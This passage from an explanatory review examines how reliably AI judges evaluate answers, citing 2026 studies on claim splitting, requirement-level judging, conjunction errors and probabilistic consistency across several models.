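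Splitting the candidate answer into claims worked at least as well as judging it whole when the task was to spot answers that contradicted the reference. On questions about common misconceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 97.5 per cent of the time with splitting and 94.5 per cent without. The judge's list of claims to check includes any false claim in the answer but not what the answer omits.

Zhang tried other wordings on a smaller set of ASQA answers, including one that asked for completeness, and splitting the candidate still did worse. In a further check, some judges had to fill in the same lists of claims but were told to judge the candidate whole. On 50 answers, Opus 4.6 scored 80 per cent this way, compared with 78 per cent when it split the candidate and 88 per cent when it judged the candidate whole in the usual format. GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern. Much of the loss from splitting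 may therefore come from the reply format, though 50 answers are too few to be sure.

The ranking also depends on what "supported" means. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted several that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. By these labels, splitting the candidate did slightly better than judging it whole for all three judges, and splitting the reference did worst. So a method can judge every part correctly and still be right or wrong about the whole, depending on whether a supported answer must be complete. One person's labels for 60 answers can't show which standard most people would prefer.

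An AI judge may also get the parts wrong. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 141 instructions containing 653 separate requirements in total. One instruction asked for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree", meets the requirements about number and grammar but contains the letter "e".

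People marked each requirement as met, partly met or not met, and the researchers compared the judges' marks with these. Responses met 555 of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would be right 85 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues found that judges with strong overall results were not always equally good at finding the rarer failures. Letting judges reason before answering made them more accurate but did not consistently make their verdicts more stable.

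Neither experiment tests whether a judge who endorses an answer also endorses each of its parts. Zhang scored one overall verdict for each answer, and Lee and colleagues scored a verdict on each requirement. Testing this would require both kinds of verdict from the same judge about the same answer.

### Whether separate judgements fit together

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating "A and B" as more likely than A. People often make it when B fits a stereotype. An AI judge that often made this mistake might pass a whole report but fail one of its statements.

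Some recent models rarely rate a conjunction above one of its parts on simple questions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested this with 50 items. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 3 and Mistral Large did so between 0 and 10 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

The same models were less coherent in other ways. In a test where the evidence for or against an outcome grew steadily stronger, the five models' ratings moved in the wrong direction in 27 to 47 per cent of cases. Sonnet 4.6 also gave probabilities of success and failure that added up to about 92 per cent on average, rather than 100. A judge like this might give a report a 60 per cent chance of being correct and, when asked separately, a 32 per cent chance of containing an error. Whether the judge seems to endorse the report could then depend on which question it is asked.

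Results on a famous puzzle may not carry over to a new one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a conjunction problem with two options: that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly all 500 times, but it chose wrongly all 500 times on an edited version with the same logic. This is one model and one pair of puzzles, but it is a good reason not to rely on the original puzzle alone.

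Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested both steps directly. For distribution, they told 29 models that two people would probably both be at a party, and asked whether it followed that one of them would probably be there, which it does. For agglomeration, they said separately that each person would probably be there, and asked whether it followed that both probably would. It doesn't, because if each independently has a 60 per cent chance of coming, the chance that both come is 36 per cent.

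Each range in the table covers two wordings of the same problem.

| Model | Correctly accepts distribution | Correctly rejects agglomeration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82–95% | 99–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 56–96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23–66% | 94–95% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90–98% | 4–100% |
| Average of 29 models | 85–89% | 39–52% |

On average, models did better on distribution than on agglomeration, but part of the difference comes from a tendency to answer yes. Several small models accepted nearly every inference of both kinds, which gave them almost perfect scores on distribution and zero on agglomeration. GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, often rejected valid inferences. Wording also affected the results. Sonnet 4.6 rejected agglomeration 96 per cent of the time when the question concerned two people at one event, but only 56 per cent when it concerned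 one person doing two things.

Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and counted only the first word of the open models' answers, so the models might do better if allowed to reason first. They also supplied the premises themselves, so their results show whether a model recognises that "probably A" follows from "probably A and B", not whether it would accept a particular statement from a report it had approved.

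In a closer test, a researcher would ask a model for a verdict on the report and, in a separate conversation, for its opinion of statement 17. The researcher would also have to ask each question several times, because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. Lee and colleagues measured such changes by asking for the same verdicts five times. Mismatches between the model's answers about the report and the statement would suggest that it treats whole and part differently only if they were more frequent than these changes.

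*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) has a few forecasting examples of this kind. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 per cent chance that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of the Donbas at the end of October 2026. In another, it gave an 80 per cent chance that Russia would control at least 75 per cent. The second claim implies the first, so it can't be more likely. A judge that required 75 per cent confidence would accept the stronger claim and not the weaker one. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate contradictions and ran the model with little reasoning, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

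*Operadic consistency* (2026) compared the answer a model gave directly with the answer it reached by working through sub-questions. Among 12 models, those whose two answers agreed more often tended to be more accurate. When another AI model did the scoring, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 on four sets of questions. On one set, it fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant under that set's standard scoring rule. The models were answering questions, not judging someone else's answers. The correlation is also across models, so it doesn't show that a particular answer is wrong whenever it conflicts with the answers to its sub-questions.
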